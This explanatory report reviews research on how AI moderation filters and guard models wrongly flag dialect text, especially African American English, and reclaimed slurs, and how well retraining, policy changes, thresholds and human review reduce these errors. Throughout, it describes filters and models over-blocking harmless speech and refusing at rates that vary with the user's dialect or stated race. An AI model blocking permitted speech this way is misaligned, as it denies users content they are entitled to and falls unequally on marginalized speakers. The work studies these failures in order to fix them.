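No native speaker wrote or checked the requests in this test. Kim and colleagues had a second model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, translate every dialect version back into standard English and compared the result with the original. OpenAI's service gave the original and the back-translation the same verdict in 98.9% of cases, and another model judged that 98.5% of the pairs had the same content. The match was weakest, at 93%, for harmless requests in Chicano English, which also produced the highest false-positive rate. This check also can't detect coarse or exaggerated wording that the first model added, because the second model may have removed it when translating back.

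Language models often write African American English badly. Dunlap and McCoy (2026), in *Evaluating the Usage of African-American Vernacular English in Large Language Models*, compared interviews and tweets by speakers of the dialect with imitations by three models. In the tweets, the habitual "be" appeared in 44 of every 10,000 sentences by people, 36 by Gemma and 4 by Llama. In the interviews, "ain't" appeared in 85 of every 10,000 sentences by people, 254 by Gemma and fewer than one by GPT-4o-mini. The models' interviews also repeated stereotypes about poverty, gangs and absent fathers. A filter tested on one model's version of the dialect could therefore produce quite different results on another's.

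Machine-made dialect could distort the error rates in either direction. It could hide a filter's bias by leaving out the dialect's typical grammar, or exaggerate it by overusing slang. *LLMs Silently Correct African American English* (2026) cites earlier findings that machine-made dialect understates the effects of real dialect on language models, but those findings did not come from tests of moderation filters.

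Tweets in African American English and tweets in standard English differ in subject, tone and swearing as well as dialect, so a difference in how often filters flag them may have several causes. The best comparison would pair natural text by speakers of the dialect with a faithful standard English version. *LLMs Silently Correct African American English* provides 17,479 such pairs. A model translated tweets into standard English, and three native speakers checked a sample of 2,000. In 91% of cases, all three agreed on whether the translation had kept the meaning.

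That study used the pairs to test whether general-purpose models gave both versions the same mood label. After the researchers excluded most of the disagreements that translation might explain, the two versions still received different labels for between 13% and 48% of the tweets, depending on the model. Labelling a tweet as positive or negative is a different task from filtering, but a model that mislabels a text's mood could easily misclassify whether it is abusive.

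Faisal, Rahman and Anastasopoulos (2024), in *Dialectal Toxicity Detection*, studied a task closer to filtering. They asked three fairly small language models to rate the toxicity of statements in 60 varieties of ten languages or language groups. Computer programs produced nearly all of the dialect text, though one Bengali speaker also recorded sentences in their own words. The models' accuracy differed by only 2 to 4 percentage points on average between the English dialects and standard English.

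This is weak reassurance, because the models may have been about equally wrong on every variety. They agreed with human ratings only about half the time across all of them. The measure also combines wrong blocks with misses. In addition, the models' instructions included a warning that the statements were in various dialects, which a filter in ordinary use usually doesn't get.

### Why no single rate exists

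The two studies from 2019 show how much these figures can vary. Both trained a classifier on the same collection and ran it on tweets from the same source. Davidson and colleagues' classifier labelled 17% of the tweets by users of Black-aligned language offensive, while Sap and colleagues' classifier gave an average probability of 39% that a tweet was offensive. The two teams used different kinds of classifier, chose the tweets differently and used slightly different measures. The ratio between dialects was more stable, with the rate for African American English at least double the rate for white-aligned English in both studies.

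How often filters wrongly block dialect also depends on the type of text. Of the 16 training-data filters that Deas and colleagues tested, 11 were more likely to keep transcripts of African American English conversations than tweets or song lyrics in the dialect. Spoken conversation contains the dialect's grammar but less of the vocabulary found in lyrics and on social media. A test based on rap lyrics would therefore probably show a much higher rate of wrongful blocking than one based on interviews.

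A filter can wrongly block some dialects more often than standard English and others less often. NSFW-T's false-positive rate is 44% for Chicano English and 8% for Jamaican English, compared with 16% for standard English. Its average over the five dialects, 24%, is far from the rate for either dialect. To be useful, a false-positive rate has to be reported with the filter and its threshold, the dialect, the kind of text and who wrote it. It should also come with the rate for matching text in standard English, because a filter that wrongly blocks 5% of both is not making more errors on dialect.

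### How much dialect do models write?

An output filter can block dialect only if the model writes it, and models often don't. *LLMs Silently Correct African American English* tested six open models by giving them the first part of a tweet in African American English and two possible endings. After "But I ain't doing no dishes", five of the six preferred "I'm going to stay in my room" to "Imma stay in my room". Standard English endings were more predictable on average for all six models, even after an opening in African American English. The preference was strongest around double negatives such as "ain't nobody".

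The models differed more when choosing an ending in a multiple-choice question. After an opening in the dialect, Phi-4 chose the standard version 60% of the time, DeepSeek-R1 chose each version about equally often, and Gemma-3 chose the dialect version 63% of the time. The test covered short continuations, not whole conversations, but Dunlap and McCoy report similar behavior from earlier research, in which GPT models answered speakers of various dialects in standard English.

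Training data may be part of the reason. Deas and colleagues estimate that African American English makes up at most 0.18% of the documents in any of the training collections they studied, and filters such as the C4 word list removed some of that text.

If a model rarely writes in dialect, its output filter will have few chances to block dialect wrongly, and a random sample of replies may contain too little dialect to measure the rate. A low count of wrong blocks also wouldn't mean that the product served speakers of the dialect well. For example, a chatbot asked to tidy up a message might rewrite it all in standard English, which would remove the user's dialect without adding to the count.

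Differences in how often models refuse requests can also hide wrongful blocking of dialect. Haq and Saldías (2026), in *Dialect vs Demographics*, gave two open models requests on gender, race, religion and politics. The models refused less often when the instruction was in African American or Singaporean English than when it was in standard English. They refused more often when the user stated in standard English that he was Black. The study used a single machine-drafted instruction for each dialect, so the result may not extend to how people actually write. If a filter wrongly blocked more replies to people writing in these dialects, the lower refusal rate could offset the extra blocking, and a count of unanswered requests would show no difference.

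No published study appears to have measured how often current guard models such as Llama Guard, ShieldGemma or WildGuard wrongly block African American English, whether people or models wrote it. Sabadin and colleagues tested guard models in eleven languages but did not compare dialects of English. They point out that African American English is a variety of English, the language for which developers have the most data. More data may therefore not fix the problem if filters still learn from the labels to treat the dialect as a sign of abuse.

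Testing these guard models would require both natural and machine-made dialect. Natural writing matters for messages that users ask a chatbot to translate, quote or lightly edit. Machine-made dialect, including its stereotypes, is the more realistic test for stories and replies that the chatbot writes itself, because that is the text the filter will receive.

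## How often do filters wrongly block reclaimed slurs?

In published tests, filters have flagged from just under 20% to 100% of harmless texts containing a reclaimed slur when given no extra guidance about the author or about such slurs. The tests used social media posts and short sentences written by researchers, so these figures don't cover chatbot replies.

### HateCheck's 81 cases

HateCheck, the set of short functional tests, includes 81 harmless uses of reclaimed slurs, such as "I'm the freshest n***a in the room." In the winter of 2020–21, Röttger and colleagues ran these cases through two commercial filters, Perspective (using its score for attacks on identity) and Two Hat's SiftNinja. They also tested two small language models they had trained on different collections of labelled tweets. The four systems classified between 18.5% and 39.5% of the cases correctly.

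The table shows the share of cases each system flagged. The last row gives HateCheck's hateful uses of slurs for comparison.

| Slur | Cases | Tweet model A | Tweet model B | Perspective | SiftNinja |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| n-word, "-a" form | 19 | 11% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| f-word, long and short forms | 32 | 100% | 94% | 100% | 100% |
| "queer" | 15 | 100% | 27% | 20% | 100% |
| b-word | 15 | 0% | 7% | 27% | 0% |
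| All reclaimed uses | 81 | 60% | 67% | 72% | 81% |
| Hateful uses of slurs | 144 | 60% | 41% | 66% | 50% |

No system flagged hateful uses noticeably more often than reclaimed ones, and three flagged them less often. The two tests contain different mixes of slurs, which may explain part of that gap. But a filter that reliably told the two uses apart would have flagged almost none of the 81 reclaimed cases and almost all of the 144 hateful ones.

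Of the filters tested, SiftNinja responded most crudely to particular words. It missed 91% of the hateful cases in HateCheck, including nearly every threat, but flagged every reclaimed use of the n-word, the f-word and "queer".

The two tweet models show how much depends on the training labels. They have the same design, but A passed 17 of the 19 cases with the n-word and B passed none. The people who labelled A's tweets could choose "offensive" as well as "hateful", and Röttger and colleagues counted "offensive" tweets as not hateful. Labellers had probably marked many tweets with the n-word as "offensive", so A learned that the word alone was not a sign of hate, but it did not learn the same about the f-word.

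A more recent guard model did somewhat better. Sabadin and colleagues found that the smallest version of Qwen3Guard, released in 2025, wrongly flagged 52% of the reclaimed slurs. Its error rate may be higher on new cases, because the model may have trained on HateCheck's published ones.

### Drag queens and white nationalists

The best-known finding in this area comes from *Fighting Hate Speech, Silencing Drag Queens?* (Dias Oliva, Antonialli and Gomes, 2021), which used Perspective to score tweets by prominent American drag queens. Perspective rated a significant number of their accounts as more toxic than those of white nationalists. The researchers connect this to "mock impoliteness", the playful insults that some LGBTQ people trade to cope with hostility, because Perspective scored the insults as if they were sincere.

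The comparison doesn't give an error rate, because Perspective estimates whether a comment is rude or disrespectful, not whether it is hateful. A white nationalist can argue politely for expelling people. Some of the drag queens' high scores may also have been right by Perspective's definition, since a friendly insult can still break a rule against swearing. A company that used the scores to find hateful accounts would have investigated some of the drag queens before some of the white nationalists.

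### The same sentence from two authors

A filter can also be tested on whether it handles the same sentence properly when the author changes. In *Harmful Speech Detection by Language Models Exhibits Gender-Queer Dialect Bias*, Dorn, Morstatter and colleagues (2024) picked 109 tweets that used a slur in a seemingly harmless way, all by people who listed non-binary pronouns in their profiles. They then replaced the slur with each of eight words in turn. One example is "Dear GOD I wish I had another [slur] coworker". The eight words were "queer", the f-word, a slur for lesbians, and five terms for trans or gender-nonconforming people.

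Six transgender and non-binary annotators judged the texts, with two people reading each one. They rated 15.5% of the texts harmful if the author belonged to the group the slur names, and 82.4% if the author did not. A filter that ignores the author cannot come close to matching both sets of answers.

Some of that difference follows from the definition the annotators received. It lists nine ways an outsider's post can be harmful, including using a slur as an insult and stereotyping a minority. Only two apply to everyone: making someone reasonably fear injury, and defending an oppressive system. A post in which one group member uses a slur to insult another might therefore not count as harmful.

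The researchers tested Perspective, an open toxicity classifier called Detoxify, and three language models: GPT-3.5, Llama 2 and Mistral. When the annotators assumed that the author belonged to the group, they found harm in only 18% of the texts that GPT-3.5 flagged, 19% of those that Llama 2 flagged and 24% of those that Mistral flagged.

In 464 of the texts, both annotators saw clear signs that the author belonged to the group, such as the word "us". Because no F1 score on these texts was higher than 0.24, Dorn and colleagues conclude that the systems did worst on them. But F1 falls when harmful texts are rare, and the published results are consistent with only 15 of the 464 being harmful. Mistral judged about 93% of the texts correctly in the run that scored 0.24. *Flagged for Being Queer* (Cohen, 2024), the University of Southern California's article on the research, mistakes F1 for accuracy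 when it says that models were in some cases "right less than 24% of the time".

False-positive rates give a clearer picture. The paper doesn't report them, but its figures imply the following approximate rates for the 449 harmless texts:

| System | Harmless texts flagged |
|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 60% |
| Detoxify | 50% |
| Llama 2 | 45% |
| Mistral | 30% |
| Perspective | 20% |

These results are for ordinary instructions. When the researchers told the language models that the author belonged to the group, GPT-3.5's rate fell to about 35% and Mistral's to about 11%, though Mistral then missed nine of the 15 harmful texts. Llama 2's rate hardly changed until the researchers also gave it four worked examples, which reduced the rate to about 15%.

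The choice of slur affected the language models' scores much more than the annotators' judgments. It explained at least 19% of the variation in each model's scores, but no more than 5% of the variation in the judgments. All three models gave their highest scores to the f-word and two of the slurs for trans people, even though each slur appeared in the same set of sentences.

The rates probably overstate how often these systems err on ordinary posts by non-binary people, because Dorn and colleagues chose tweets that Detoxify had already scored as highly toxic. This selection inflates Detoxify's error rate the most. It may also inflate Perspective's, because Detoxify's training data came from Jigsaw, Perspective's developer.

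### Eight newer systems and Perspective

In the broadest test so far, Chance and Chang used the 300 posts containing the f-word, the b-word or the n-word that members of the communities had labelled. They tested four systems built for moderation: Llama Guard 3, ShieldGemma, WildGuard and OpenAI's moderation service. For comparison, they also tested Perspective and four general-purpose models (GPT-4o, Llama 3.1, Gemma 2 and a model trained on the WildChat conversations). Each system classified the posts as "reclaimed" or "derogatory", and Chance and Chang scored its answers against the majority view of the annotators.

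About 59% of the posts were reclaimed uses according to that key, so a program that always answered "reclaimed" would be right about 59% of the time. None of the nine systems were right more often than that with the basic instructions. Two were after the researchers added definitions to the prompt.

Because accuracy can flatter a system in this way, the paper also reports Cohen's kappa, a measure of agreement on the same scale as Krippendorff's alpha, where 0 is what chance would produce. If $p_o$ is the share of posts on which the system and the annotators agree, and $p_e$ is the share on which they would agree by chance, given how often each of them uses each label, then

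$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

The program that always answers "reclaimed" agrees with the annotators on 59% of the posts, but chance would also give 59%, so its kappa is 0. Suppose a filter calls 150 of the 300 posts reclaimed and is right about 100 of them, and calls the other 150 derogatory and is right about 73. Its accuracy is slightly lower, at 58%, but chance would give only 50%. Its kappa is therefore 0.15, which means it distinguishes reclaimed from derogatory posts slightly better than chance.

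Across all 300 posts, the systems' kappas ranged from −0.10 to 0.30. Agreement was best for the b-word. For the n-word, almost every kappa was negative, and the highest was Llama 3.1's, at 0.04. There is no sign that any of the systems could tell a reclaimed use of the n-word from a derogatory one. The negative kappas don't prove that the systems were worse than guessing, because with only 100 posts per slur, a kappa can easily be off by 0.1 or more by chance.

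WildGuard had the worst result. It flagged every post that annotators had labelled reclaimed and nearly every one they had labelled derogatory. Its accuracy of 37% implies that it let through only about a dozen posts.

Llama Guard 3 also flagged reclaimed uses of the f-word and n-word at high rates. It nearly always categorized the flagged posts as "hate", whether the annotators had called them reclaimed or derogatory. By Chance and Chang's reading, flagging the reclaimed uses violated Llama Guard 3's own policy.

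ShieldGemma did best among the systems built for moderation, with an F1 of 0.45 for finding reclaimed uses. That is still poor, since always answering "reclaimed" would score 0.74.

Systems built for moderation were not consistently better or worse than general-purpose models. ShieldGemma beat Gemma 2, the model it is based on, while Llama Guard 3 and Llama 3.1 were almost tied. Chance and Chang see this as a governance problem, because whether a post containing a reclaimed slur stays up may depend on which supplier the platform chose.

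The researchers also asked the models that could write text to explain their answers and to choose which of eight options described how the post used the slur, for example in a quotation or in a discussion of identity. GPT-4o chose the same option as the annotators for 35% of the posts and Llama 3.1 for 23%, while random guessing would give 12.5%. When a model judged the f-word to be reclaimed, its explanation often mentioned LGBTQ people. For the n-word, the explanations used the words "communities" and "empowerment" but didn't mention Black people unless the prompt mentioned group membership.

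### How much these results show

The main weakness of the test is that the annotators assumed the author belonged to the group, while the basic prompt for the models does not mention the author, and Llama Guard 3 and WildGuard never received this information. A model that treated the author of an ambiguous post as an outsider could reasonably call the post derogatory, but the test would count that as an error. The test is realistic, because anyone filtering anonymous posts also doesn't know who wrote them, but its errors reflect missing information as well as poor judgment.

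The researchers also had to convert the outputs of three systems into the test's labels. They counted a post as "derogatory" if WildGuard classified it as a harmful request, if Llama Guard 3 classified it as unsafe, or if ShieldGemma gave it a probability above 0.5 of breaking its hate speech policy. But a post can use a slur affectionately and still be unsafe for another reason, such as a threat or a sexual remark. ShieldGemma's policy also prohibits racial slurs, so flagging a friendly use of the n-word may be correct under that policy but counts as a mistake in this test.

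The difference between moderating tweets and filtering model output matters even more for WildGuard, which gives separate verdicts on a user's request and on a model's reply. The researchers used only the request verdict, but a tweet isn't a request, and an earlier comparison on other kinds of rules found WildGuard much less accurate on users' messages than on replies. The 100% figure is a good reason not to use WildGuard's request verdict to moderate social media, but it is very weak evidence of how WildGuard would perform as an output filter.

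The results for OpenAI's moderation service are the hardest to interpret, because the paper describes the service both as producing a probability for each category of harm and as answering the prompt with a label and a written explanation. The service is a classifier, so it produces probabilities but doesn't write explanations. OpenAI can also supply these scores alongside a reply from one of its language models, and the paper mentions an "integrated configuration", so the explanations probably came from a language model running next to the service. That would also explain why the results resemble GPT-4o's so closely. If so, the kappa reported for the moderation service was calculated from a different system's answers.

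Many reclaimed posts received higher scores for hate or harassment than the share of annotators who found them derogatory, while many derogatory posts with the b-word scored close to zero for hate. Comparing scores with shares of annotators is imprecise, because a score of 0.4 doesn't mean that 40% of people would object.

The annotators agreed no better than chance on whether the n-word was reclaimed, so even an excellent filter might have a kappa near zero against their majority vote. Chance and Chang suggest that the poor results for the n-word fit a wider pattern in which AI systems put white users' language first. They may be right, and the explanations that left out Black people support this. But unreliable labels would produce the same low kappas, and this test can't separate the two causes.

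The posts were also harder than average, since 141 of the 300 came from DynaHate, a collection that people wrote specifically to fool a hate speech classifier. All eight newer systems date from around 2024, and companies have since released stronger models. The results are therefore good evidence that this generation of filters handled reclaimed slurs badly, but they give only a rough estimate of any one filter's error rate.

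### Empowering language in Twitch chat

Twitch, a live-streaming site, has guidelines that allow otherwise prohibited words to be used "in an empowering way or as terms of endearment" when the intent is clear. Shukla, Chong and colleagues (2025), in *Silencing Empowerment, Allowing Bigotry*, tested whether AutoMod, Twitch's automatic chat filter, allows such uses. They set up streams that nobody else could see and had bots post messages in the chat.

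For this part of the audit, the researchers had GPT-4o write educational or empowering sentences around 20 sensitive words or phrases that were not slurs. AutoMod flagged 89.5% of the sentences at a medium setting and 98.5% at the strictest setting. Elsewhere in the audit, AutoMod held back "All LGBTQ people should live freely" and listed "sexuality, sex, or gender" as the reason.

At its strictest setting, AutoMod flagged about 16% of the harmless messages from four existing collections. The much higher rates, such as nine in ten, come from sentences built around only 20 words and phrases that were likely to set it off. This test left out reclaimed slurs, so those rates don't show how often AutoMod blocks them.

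Another experiment in the audit suggests that reclaimed slurs would be wrongly blocked at least as often. The researchers took 110 hateful messages without slurs that AutoMod had missed and replaced the names of groups with slurs. AutoMod then caught all 110, and because the messages were already hateful, the slurs alone explain the change.

Some messages disappeared before they reached AutoMod, and most of these contained particular slurs. Shukla and colleagues suspect that Twitch removes these messages earlier. If so, the exception for friendly use would have no effect on those slurs, however well AutoMod handled context.

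Live chat differs from a chatbot in ways that affect both a filter's errors and their consequences. The filter has to decide almost immediately, and the messages come from many people who may be strangers to each other. AutoMod holds a flagged message for the streamer's moderators, who can still release it, whereas a blocked chatbot reply is usually lost. AutoMod also seems to judge each message separately. When the researchers mixed 100 hateful messages with 100 harmless ones, it blocked the same 35 hateful messages as when they sent the hateful ones alone. Such a filter couldn't take into account an earlier message in which the speaker said she was a lesbian.

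### Which slurs, languages and communities remain untested?

These studies cover only the n-word, the f-word, the b-word, "queer", a slur for lesbians, and five terms for trans or gender-nonconforming people. None tests slurs reclaimed by disabled people, religious minorities, immigrants or any ethnic group other than Black people. Dorn and colleagues tried to include insults aimed at non-binary people, but most didn't fit the grammar of their sentences.

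All the tests are in English. Sabadin and colleagues tested filters in eleven languages, but only the English cases include reclaimed slurs, because the multilingual version of HateCheck left them out.

These tests only partly represent the communities they include. The posts that Dorn and colleagues used came from people who state their pronouns on Twitter, and the four annotators who gave their ages were all between 25 and 34. Older people may well feel differently about these words. The tests also assign each slur to one group, so they can't show how a filter handles a sentence in which a Black gay man uses both a racial and a homophobic slur.

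None of these studies tested filters on reclaimed slurs in text that a chatbot wrote for a user, which is the largest gap in the evidence on output filters. The short posts in the existing tests often contain only the slur and a few words around it. Filters might make fewer errors if they received and used more context, such as a whole story or the user's request. Testing this would require running filters on generated dialogue, drafts and translations, both with and without the user's request.

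## What reduces these errors, and at what cost?

Retraining a filter on better-chosen examples can reduce wrong blocks without letting more abuse through, but the clearest success so far comes from a small test on requests for images. Rewriting the policy or moving the threshold is quicker, but mostly reduces one kind of error by increasing the other. Human reviewers can correct both kinds, but they are too slow for a chatbot that replies in seconds.

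### Must fewer wrong blocks mean more misses?

If a single filter's scores stay the same, raising its blocking threshold releases some texts and never blocks new ones, so wrong blocks can only fall and misses can only rise.

The rule doesn't hold between two filters, or between two versions of one. In Hu's comparison, Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B each missed about 8% of the harmful items, but Gemma wrongly flagged 27% of the harmless ones and Llama 85%. Gemma was better at telling harmful items from harmless ones. Hu also found, however, that models with fewer false alarms tended to miss more, probably because models also differ in how readily they flag anything.

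If a remedy reduces both wrong blocks and misses on the same test, the filter has become better at telling acceptable text from unacceptable text, because changing the threshold alone can't reduce both. If one falls and the other rises, the remedy may only have moved the threshold. To find out, a tester has to compare the miss rates of the old and new filters at the same false-positive rate.

### Adding dialect to the training data

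Kim and colleagues found that the image-request filter NSFW-T wrongly flagged African American English twice as often as standard English, and they also tried to close the gap. They retrained DistilBERT, the small language model underlying NSFW-T, on different mixtures of their standard and dialect requests, keeping the amount of training text the same. They put all versions of a request in either the training data or the test data, so the model never trained on a rewording of a test request.

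The table shows the average gap between a dialect's false-positive rate and that of standard English, over ten training runs.

| Training data | Training method | Average gap, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| Standard English only | Ordinary | 11.5 |
| 99.5% standard English | Ordinary | 5.2 |
| 99.5% standard English | Balanced batches | 3.0 |
| 99.5% standard English | Balanced batches and worst-group objective | 2.9 |
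| 99% standard English | Ordinary | 0.1 |
| Equal shares of six varieties | Ordinary | 0.0 |

Ordinary training minimizes the average error over all the examples, so a model can do badly on a rare dialect at almost no cost. A method called GroupDRO instead minimizes the error on whichever group is doing worst:

$$\min_{\theta}\ \max_{g}\ L_g(\theta)$$

Here $\theta$ is the model's parameters and $L_g$ is its average training error on group $g$. Kim and colleagues used twelve groups, the harmful and harmless requests in each of the six varieties. Their version of GroupDRO also balances the batches, the small sets of examples that the model learns from in turn, so that every group appears equally often. Balanced batches alone reduced the gap from 5.2 points to 3.0, and adding the worst-group objective reduced it only to 2.9, so Kim and colleagues attribute the improvement to the balanced exposure.

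The standard deviations across runs were about 6 points, so even the drop from 5.2 to 3.0 could be chance. The effect of adding dialect to the training data is better evidence that exposure helps. The training set held about 4,150 requests, so the 99% mixture contained only around 40 in dialect, or eight per dialect, yet the gap almost disappeared. Kim and colleagues call a fully balanced collection practically infeasible for marginalized dialects, but their results suggest that a filter may not need one.

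A filter in commercial use would probably be harder to repair. The retrained model got nearly every test request right, which suggests that the task was easy. The harmless requests began as photo captions and the harmful ones came from a separate collection, so the model may have told them apart by style. Even before retraining, the model missed hardly any harmful requests, so the experiment provides little evidence on whether closing the gap lets more harmful text through.

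The labels were also unusually clean, because each dialect request kept the label of its standard English original and no annotator could mistake dialect for abuse. The tweet collections that Sap and colleagues examined in 2019 contained plenty of African American English, but annotators had labelled much of it offensive. Adding more tweets labelled this way would only teach a filter the same mistake.

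### Balancing identity terms

OpenAI tried a similar remedy for identity terms. In *A Holistic Approach to Undesired Content Detection in the Real World*, Markov, Zhang and colleagues (2022) report that early versions of the company's moderation model confidently classified the words "black women" as hateful. They filled templates such as "[subject] is selfish" with either a group, which made the sentence hateful, or an object such as "black blanket", which made it harmless. These examples were meant to teach the model that neither the insult nor the word "black" is enough to make a sentence hateful.

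Adding 69,000 such examples raised the model's average precision on hate from 0.42 to 0.55 but lowered it on graphic violence from 0.17 to 0.09. Average precision summarizes precision across all thresholds, so the gain on hate means the model ranked texts better and had not just become more lenient. Real examples helped much more than templates. When the researchers added 60,000 labelled texts from OpenAI's own traffic, average precision on hate reached 0.84.

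The bias did not go away. Markov and colleagues say that the word "gay" may still raise the hate score, and an audit by Hartmann and colleagues found the same effect in OpenAI's service two years later. One reason may be that the published template puts real groups only in hateful sentences, so harmless sentences about gay people would have to come from the rest of the training data.

OpenAI's *Omni-moderation-2024-09-26 Information for developers* (2026) describes the same method for the current model and says it reduces bias "to some degree". The document gives no error rates by group, and the improvement it quotes is the one from 2022.

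Companies that use someone else's filter usually can't retrain it, but they can correct its scores. In *Debiasing Text Safety Classifiers through a Fairness-Aware Ensemble* (2024), Sturman, Joshi and colleagues trained a very small model, with roughly a thousand parameters, that combines the scores of three existing classifiers into one. They measured which groups this model treated worst, then retrained it with more examples about those groups.

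The researchers measured bias by calculating how much the scores varied within sets of sentences that differed only in the group named. For hate, this variance fell by 66%. Moving all the scores closer together would also lower the variance, but that alone would not raise average precision, which rose by 14% on the swapped sentences. On the original test set, average precision fell by 1.8%.

The examples Sturman and colleagues chose to publish include corrections of both kinds of error. The score for a question about how to advise someone coming out as gay fell from 0.50 to 0.02, and the score for a request to write a threatening letter to Latinos rose from 0.11 to 0.94. A language model wrote or reworded much of the training and test text, so the gains may be smaller on text written by people.

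### When a remedy works on one test and fails on another

Training on altered sentences can also backfire. In *Counterfactually Augmented Data and Unintended Bias*, Sen, Samory and colleagues (2022) replaced half of a hate speech classifier's training data with posts that people had edited just enough to reverse the label. Some edits inserted a negation, for example, and others changed the group named. They tested the classifiers trained with and without the edited posts on HateCheck and on real tweets that mentioned identity groups.

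| Test | Wrong flags, before and after | Misses, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| HateCheck | 24% → 8% | 35% → 13% |
| Tweets with identity terms | 36% → 43% | 44% → 24% |

On HateCheck, the classifier missed less hate and wrongly flagged fewer harmless sentences, so it had become better at telling the two apart on that test. It now correctly passed statements such as "I absolutely adore Muslims." On the tweets, it caught more hate but also wrongly flagged more harmless posts. One pair of error rates isn't enough to tell how much of that change was equivalent to lowering the threshold for flagging.

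Sen and colleagues suspect that edits to the group's name taught the classifier to rely on the name. Classifiers trained only on those edits generally had the most false positives, and mixing several types of edit helped. A company that tested its new filter only on HateCheck would have seen an improvement, even though the filter would have flagged more harmless tweets by people writing about their own group.

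### Training a classifier to ignore dialect

An older approach leaves the training data alone and changes what the classifier learns from it. Xia, Field and Tsvetkov (2020), in *Demoting Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection*, built a system in three parts. An encoder turns a tweet into a list of numbers. From those numbers, a classifier predicts whether the tweet is abusive, and an "adversary" tries to guess whether it is in African American English. The encoder's training rewards it for helping the classifier and for reducing the adversary to a coin toss:

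$$\text{loss} = \alpha L_{\text{abuse}} + (1-\alpha) L_{\text{coin toss}}$$

$L_{\text{abuse}}$ is the classifier's error, and $L_{\text{coin toss}}$ measures how far the adversary's guesses are from 50%. The researchers set $\alpha$ to 0.05, which puts most of the weight on hiding the dialect.

On one collection of tweets, the share of harmless tweets in African American English that the system flagged as offensive fell from 20.9% to 17.7%, while overall accuracy fell from 81.2% to 80.3%. Xia and colleagues don't report how many abusive tweets in the dialect the system missed, so some of the improvement may have come from flagging fewer tweets.

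On a second collection, the rate of wrong flags rose from 38.3% to 42.6%. Xia and colleagues point out that annotators had labelled 97% of its test tweets in African American English as toxic. That left only 49 harmless ones, so the rise amounts to about two tweets. But the method also failed to help on a separate sample of 20,000 tweets, where the rate rose from 23.7% to 24.3%. If nearly every training example in a dialect is labelled toxic, a classifier can hardly learn to distinguish the dialect from toxicity.

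The dialect was also hard to remove. The adversary's accuracy fell by only 2 to 10 percentage points, and further training made the abuse classifier much worse. Hiding the dialect may also be the wrong aim, since a reader sometimes needs to recognize it to see that a phrase is harmless. In the 2019 labelling experiment by Sap and colleagues, people called fewer tweets offensive when they knew the dialect.

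### Adding reclaimed use to the policy

If a filter takes a written policy as input, its operator can change the policy without retraining the filter. Chance and Chang tried this with ShieldGemma by adding a statement to its hate speech policy that reclaimed language is not a violation. ShieldGemma's F1 for finding reclaimed uses among the 300 labelled posts rose from 0.45 to 0.64.

Most of that gain came from the filter becoming more lenient towards all the posts. ShieldGemma's scores fell by an average of 0.13 for reclaimed posts and 0.06 for derogatory ones. For the n-word the two drops were almost the same, at 0.15 and 0.13, and for the b-word the scores of derogatory posts fell further. Flagging fewer posts of either kind raises this F1 score, because most of the posts were reclaimed and the score measures only how well the filter finds those. A program that always answered "reclaimed"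 would still score higher, at 0.74.

Chance and Chang conclude that the new sentence didn't help ShieldGemma distinguish reclaimed from derogatory uses, which is convincing for the n-word and the b-word. For the f-word, judging by their averages, scores for reclaimed posts fell noticeably more than scores for derogatory ones. The sentence may therefore have helped there, but with 100 posts per slur, the evidence is weak. The sentence also made ShieldGemma more likely to miss real abuse.

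The general-purpose models received a longer prompt that defined "reclaimed", "derogatory" and eight ways a post can use a slur. GPT-4o and Gemma 2 improved. Llama 3 and the WildChat model got worse, because most of the answers they changed had been right. The WildChat model's accuracy at choosing among the eight uses fell from 28% to 5%, because it began putting nearly every post into the same three categories.

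The longer prompt also included the annotators' assumption that the author belonged to the group, so some of the improvement may come from that assumption rather than from the definitions. The models' explanations are another reason for doubt, because they repeated words from the prompt, such as "camaraderie" and "low opinion", where they had previously cited details of the post.

Chance and Chang consider Llama Guard 3 and WildGuard impossible to steer in this way. A company that found either of them blocking reclaimed slurs would have to retrain it or use another filter.

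### Moving the threshold

Raising ShieldGemma's threshold slightly would have had much the same effect. With a threshold of 0.5, a 0.13 drop in score changes the decision only for posts that had scored between 0.5 and 0.63.

Changing the threshold works well when a filter ranks texts properly but blocks too many or too few of them. Neither a new threshold nor better calibration can correct a poor ranking, such as one that places a friendly use of a slur above a hostile one.

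Setting a separate threshold for each dialect could narrow the gap in error rates. NSFW-T wrongly flagged more harmless requests in African American English than in standard English but missed fewer harmful ones, so a higher threshold for African American English would bring the two dialects' error rates closer together. But the filter would first have to recognize the dialect, and the program researchers commonly use for this is often wrong. People could also write abuse in the dialect to get the more lenient threshold.

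Where to set a threshold depends on how much worse a miss is than a wrong block. Hu combines the two errors into one cost:

$$\text{cost} = (1-\pi)f + \pi\lambda m$$

As before, $\pi$ is the share of texts that break the policy, $f$ the false-positive rate and $m$ the miss rate. The new term, $\lambda$, is the number of wrong blocks considered as bad as one miss. The same formula can be used to compare two thresholds or two filters.

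Gemma 2 wrongly flagged 27% of harmless items and missed 8% of harmful ones, while OLMo 2 wrongly flagged 10% and missed 54%. At those rates, for a chatbot that breaks its policy in one reply out of a thousand, Gemma 2 is the better choice only if a miss is more than about 370 times as bad as a wrong block. Someone might accept that ratio for threats of violence, but it is hard to defend for swearing. Both filters would have different error rates on ordinary conversations, so a company would need to redo the calculation with its own figures.

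### Sending uncertain cases to people

A filter can also decide only the cases it is confident about and pass the rest to a person. Hu tested this by setting aside the half of the items each model was least confident about. Gemma 2's error rate on the remaining half was 8%, compared with 17% on all items. OLMo 2 still got 25% of the remaining half wrong, down from about 32%, because it was often confident when wrong.

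Review of this kind therefore does little to reduce errors that a filter makes with high confidence. If a filter gives almost every text with the n-word a very high score, friendly uses will almost never reach a reviewer. Chance and Chang recommend choosing cases by type instead, and sending reviewers any text whose meaning depends on who is speaking. That would catch the high-confidence errors, but reviewers may disagree about how to classify these texts, just as community members disagreed about reclaimed uses of the n-word.

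Reviewing half of all replies also takes a lot of staff time. If a chatbot produces a million replies a day and a reviewer needs 30 seconds for each, reviewing half of them would take over 4,000 hours a day. Checking only the 10,890 replies that the filter in the earlier example blocked would take about 90 hours. Reviewers could then correct wrong blocks, but they would not catch any of the offensive replies the filter missed.

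Speed is the harder problem for human review, because someone talking to a chatbot expects an answer in seconds, while a social media company can hold a post for an hour. A chatbot company could block the reply and restore it after review, but the user may have given up by then. It could also show the reply at once and check it afterwards, but the user will already have read it. Either way, a stranger reads part of a private conversation. Proebsting and colleagues note that generative AI systems usually remove flagged text automatically, without human review, and describe moderation as generally low-paid and emotionally disturbing work.

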